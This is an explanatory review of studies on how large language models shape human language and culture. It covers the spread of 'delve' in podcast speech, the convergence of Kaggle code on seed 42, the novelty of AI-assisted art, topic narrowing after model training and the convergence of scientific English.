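*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts because speakers in unscripted conversation have to produce a word like "delve" themselves. In an abstract, the word may show only that the author pasted in a chatbot's sentence. The current version of the study covers 824,634 English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026. Software selected episodes in which at least two people talked and the speech sounded spontaneous.

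To estimate how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They weighted these words so that their combined use followed the same trend as "delve" before the chatbot's release. Later differences between "delve" and this combination measure the effect of the release.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, 44% more science and technology podcast episodes contained "delve" than expected from the control (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker, and 9% in a general sample of podcasts. Sports podcasts showed a 7% fall.

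The pattern extended to other words. The researchers had ChatGPT models edit human texts and ranked 3,535 words by how much the models favoured them. Of the top 36 words, 28 became more common in speech after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly declined. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable rise.

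This is good evidence that ChatGPT's release changed how people speak, at least in these podcasts, but it doesn't show how the words reached the speakers. Some may have talked to ChatGPT or used a chatbot to prepare for the episode, while others may have read AI-edited articles or picked up the words from colleagues. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, also leaves open whether AI-associated words rose because people were using the tools or because their own language had changed.

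In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether people keep using a chatbot's words after talking with it. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

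Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbot's influence is clear, but the test came only minutes later and used everyday words they already knew. The effect was about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation. ChatGPT differs from a human partner mainly in reach, because one model can repeat the same word choices to millions of people.

The podcast figures also help to separate scientists picking up chatbots' words from chatbots writing the text of abstracts. "Delve" rose by 44% in speech, while "delves" became 28 times as common as predicted in abstracts, a rise of 2,700%. If scientists had adopted the word in their own writing only as much as podcasters did, that would account for less than 2% of the rise in abstracts. The comparison is rough, because people speak and write differently, but it suggests that chatbots wrote most of the extra "delves".

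By the last six months of recordings, use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. The decline began around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI made a newer model free. GPT-5 also uses the word much less than earlier models did. Yakura and colleagues think speakers avoided it and that OpenAI responded, but the company hasn't explained the change. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common.

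The evidence for each link in this chain has a different strength:

| Link | Evidence so far | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour these words | Experimental, but weak and without "delve" | Ratings of texts that differ in a single word |
| Preference training makes models overuse them | Correlational, with several changes at once | Copies of one model trained with and without the ratings |
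| The words enter abstracts | Correlational, with very large effects | Authors' drafts from before and after AI editing |
| A chatbot's words enter its users' speech | Experimental, over a few minutes | A trial lasting several months |
| The words spread through speech | A natural experiment based on ChatGPT's release | Recordings matched with speakers' chatbot use |
| People's changed language alters later models | Missing | Models trained on human speech from before and after 2022 |

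None of these studies links the words to revenue or engagement. A firm could have produced the same fashion while earning nothing from it.

### Code that looks alike

Another widespread habit, using 42 as a random seed, almost certainly didn't begin with raters' tastes. Programs that use random numbers often start from a seed, a number that lets other people reproduce the result. Programmers usually don't care which seed they use, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

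Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people had published for 285 data-science competitions on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Among programs that set a seed, about 42% already used the number 42 when ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, the share was 91.9%. It had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and grew by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (The paper gives the later rate as 0.92, but in its own statistical model that figure is the increase in the rate.)

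The joke was already in human-written code, and AI assistants probably learned it there. Programmers then accepted it because they had no reason to change it. Castro and colleagues describe this kind of default, except that here nobody gives anything up by accepting it.

Burtch also measured in two ways whether competitors' programs as a whole had become more alike. The first compared the text of the code, such as the names of variables. The second used software that rates programs as similar if they do similar things, even when the wording differs. He tested both measures on artificial examples and hid the seeds so they couldn't affect the results.

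After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same competition became more alike, and the average distance between them fell by a little under a tenth. Names, data loading and plotting converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch attributes this to programmers telling the assistant which algorithm they want but leaving the routine parts to it.

He measured variety in two ways and found no significant convergence in approach. The estimate based on average distance is so uncertain that approaches could have converged as fast as the text did. The count of independent ways in which programs differ is stronger evidence, because it is consistent with only a very slow decline in variety. But on the distance measure, competitions with more signs of AI use had somewhat more similar approaches, with an effect about half as large as for the text.

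Burtch found a similar pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so new competitors who let AI do everything don't explain the convergence. He also found that programs with comments that looked AI-written were more likely to use 42, even among programs by the same person. These comparisons make AI a likely cause, but competitors chose whether to use it and whether to publish their code.

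Kaggle's incentives may also have protected variety. A competitor who copies everyone else's approach is unlikely to win, so the prize may work like the originality bonus in Jo and Raghavan's experiment. Programmers doing routine work have less reason to look for an unusual solution, so Burtch's results may not hold for ordinary software.

In competitions where programs were more alike, scores fell further when the organisers tested the programs on data that competitors hadn't seen, possibly because the competitors had adapted to the same quirks in the public data. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a choice that is harmless for one person might create a shared weakness when everyone makes it.

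### Pictures and viewers' favourites

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee examined more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. They estimated that adopting AI image generators raised artists' output by 25% and the chance that a viewer would mark a picture as a favourite by 50%.

The average picture by an AI user became less novel in both subject and visual style. Even the most unusual styles became less novel over time, but the most novel subjects became more novel.

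Average novelty can fall while the range of ideas grows. Suppose artists make 100 pictures, and 20 have an unusual subject. With AI they make 200, and 30 have an unusual subject. The unusual share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but there are ten more unusual pictures. Someone who browses the platform at random will find it more repetitive, while someone who searches for unusual pictures will have more to choose from. Whether culture has become less varied for its audience therefore depends partly on how the platform ranks pictures.

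The favourites are the closest measure of audience preference in these studies. They show that viewers responded well to AI-assisted pictures, but not that viewers' choices reduced visual variety. The image generators may have had a limited range of styles from the start. To find out whether favourites narrowed the range further, researchers would need to know whether artists copied the styles that earned favourites, or whether developers used favourites in training.

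Artists also chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ambition or in how fast their work was changing. Zhou and Lee continued this work with Bin Gu in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025), which concerns the artists who contribute new ideas. Burtch points out that the artists in both studies, unlike Kaggle competitors, didn't all work on the same task, so a change in what the audience wanted could have made their pictures more alike even without AI.

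### Narrower topics

A model can also become less varied in the subjects it raises. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) presents a way to identify which subjects gain or lose prominence after a model's initial training. A single variety score would show that a model had become more repetitive, but not which subjects had disappeared.

The researchers asked models for promising solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They tested base and later-trained versions of models from eight open families, along with some commercial models and one specialised in climate questions. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics, then estimated how further training changed the chance that a model would mention each one. They report that the narrowing affects which solutions models present, and that specialised models can preserve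 a broader range.

The researchers compared a base model with its own later versions, which shared the same original training text. They can therefore attribute differences to later training, but not specifically to preference training, because the later versions had also learned to follow instructions and imitate example answers. Those steps could narrow the topics for a good reason, since many of the questions asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution. A model that has learned to answer such a question should mention fewer weak ideas than one that merely continues text.

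The study measures what models write, so any effect on public debate has not yet been shown. A student who asks one chatbot for one solution might never hear of the others, while a policy adviser who already knows the field could ask about a neglected one by name.

### Scientific English across countries

Sounding more like everyone else can be an advantage for scientists who write in a second language. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author working in a country where English isn't the main language. Software compared each title and abstract with those of American articles from the same field and year.

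The researchers treated an article as AI-assisted if it contained a suspect word whose use had at least quadrupled in the article's field. Relative to other articles, these articles' similarity to American writing rose by 0.15% from 2022 to 2023 and by 0.4% from 2022 to 2024. The 2024 effect was only about a tenth of the usual variation between articles. The effect was larger for teams based in a single country, for authors whose language is less similar to English, and in less prominent journals. In all three cases, authors may have had less help with their English.

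American scientists use chatbots too, so both groups might have moved towards the same AI style. Filimonovic and colleagues checked this by comparing the articles with American writing from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The result was much the same, which suggests that AI moved the articles towards an existing American standard.

Their method of detecting AI is a bigger problem. It marked only about 6% of the sample as AI-assisted, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 31% of biomedical abstracts had AI help in 2024. The comparison group therefore probably contains many AI-edited articles, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The kind of article marked also changed, because writers in 2021 had chosen the suspect words themselves, while many in 2024 had probably used a chatbot. When the researchers required two suspect words instead of one, the convergence appeared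 only in 2024 and was smaller.

Holzwarth and colleagues found a related pattern in biomedicine. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people don't speak English natively used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally. The estimated share of papers written with AI help was 37% for English-speaking countries and 72% for the others, though native speakers may simply be better at spotting and removing words that chatbots overuse.

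Authors' incentives offer a simple explanation for this convergence. Journals and reviewers favoured fluent English long before chatbots, and AI makes it easier to produce. Authors would have reason to write this way even if AI firms had never trained models on users' ratings.

### Less variety in form, more voices

Filimonovic and colleagues argue that lower language barriers could let more researchers contribute to international science and so increase the variety of ideas, even as their prose becomes more alike. They didn't measure whether this has happened. Testing this would require comparing the topics and methods of newly published authors with those of established ones.

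Other evidence suggests that AI affects wording more than content. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) summarises a study by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts. Rewriting with AI preserved the core content but made the texts more alike in complexity and weakened the clues to who had written them. Losing those clues could be welcome to a scientist whom reviewers might judge by signs of her language background, but a novelist who writes in dialect would lose part of the work.

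Some words can become more common without others becoming less so. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids didn't become correspondingly rarer in podcasts. A speaker who adds "meticulous" to a vocabulary that already includes "careful" has more words to choose from. Variety is at risk when millions of people add the same words and then stop using the alternatives. Counting popular words can't detect this, so researchers would have to follow individual speakers over time and compare their vocabularies with one another.

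Most of this research concerns English, and the effects on smaller languages could be different. Chang describes two possibilities for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. If chatbots handle Hakka badly, speakers may switch to a dominant language to get things done. If chatbots handle one standard form of it well, more people may use Hakka while its dialects fade. Chang proposes ways to study both possibilities but presents no measurements of either.
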